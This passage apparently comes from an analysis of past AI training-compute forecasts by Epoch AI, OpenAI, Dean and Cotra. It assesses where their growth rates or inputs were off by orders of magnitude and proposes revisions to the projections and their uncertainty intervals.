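The gap between Epoch AI's projection and actual training compute stayed roughly constant after GPT-4, which favours raising the projection's level rather than changing its growth rate. An error in the growth rate would make the gap widen, as it did for OpenAI's 2018 figure of 1.06 OOM a year. Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives 10^26.5 FLOP for GPT-4's release, which is 1.2 OOM too high, and 10^29.0 FLOP for Grok 4's release 28 months later, which is 2.3 OOM too high. Undisclosed runs can hardly account for the 200-fold gap at Grok 4's release.

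The forecast interval needs widening whenever it missed because of something the simulation held fixed, which for Epoch AI was the starting level and the scatter of individual runs. A practical way to choose the new width is to repeat the forecast from several past dates, using only the data available at each, and measure the errors. But forecasts for neighbouring years share most of their errors, so missing in both 2025 and 2026 is not much worse than missing once.

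Dean's estimates of chips and spending held up, so the obvious revision to the forecast is to lower the estimated share of compute that goes into a single run, or to make that estimate much more uncertain. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also lists slower growth in training compute among the reasons to expect slower progress from here.

Cotra's total for 2025 was nearly right because two errors in her inputs largely cancelled, but the inputs still need correcting. Spending started at half what she assumed, and she has it double every two years, so it would reach her cap, 1% of the largest economy's output, about two years later than she forecast. At the cap, the error in spending would no longer offset the error in compute per dollar. Each dollar would buy 2.5 times as much compute as she assumed, making the largest run 0.4 OOM larger.
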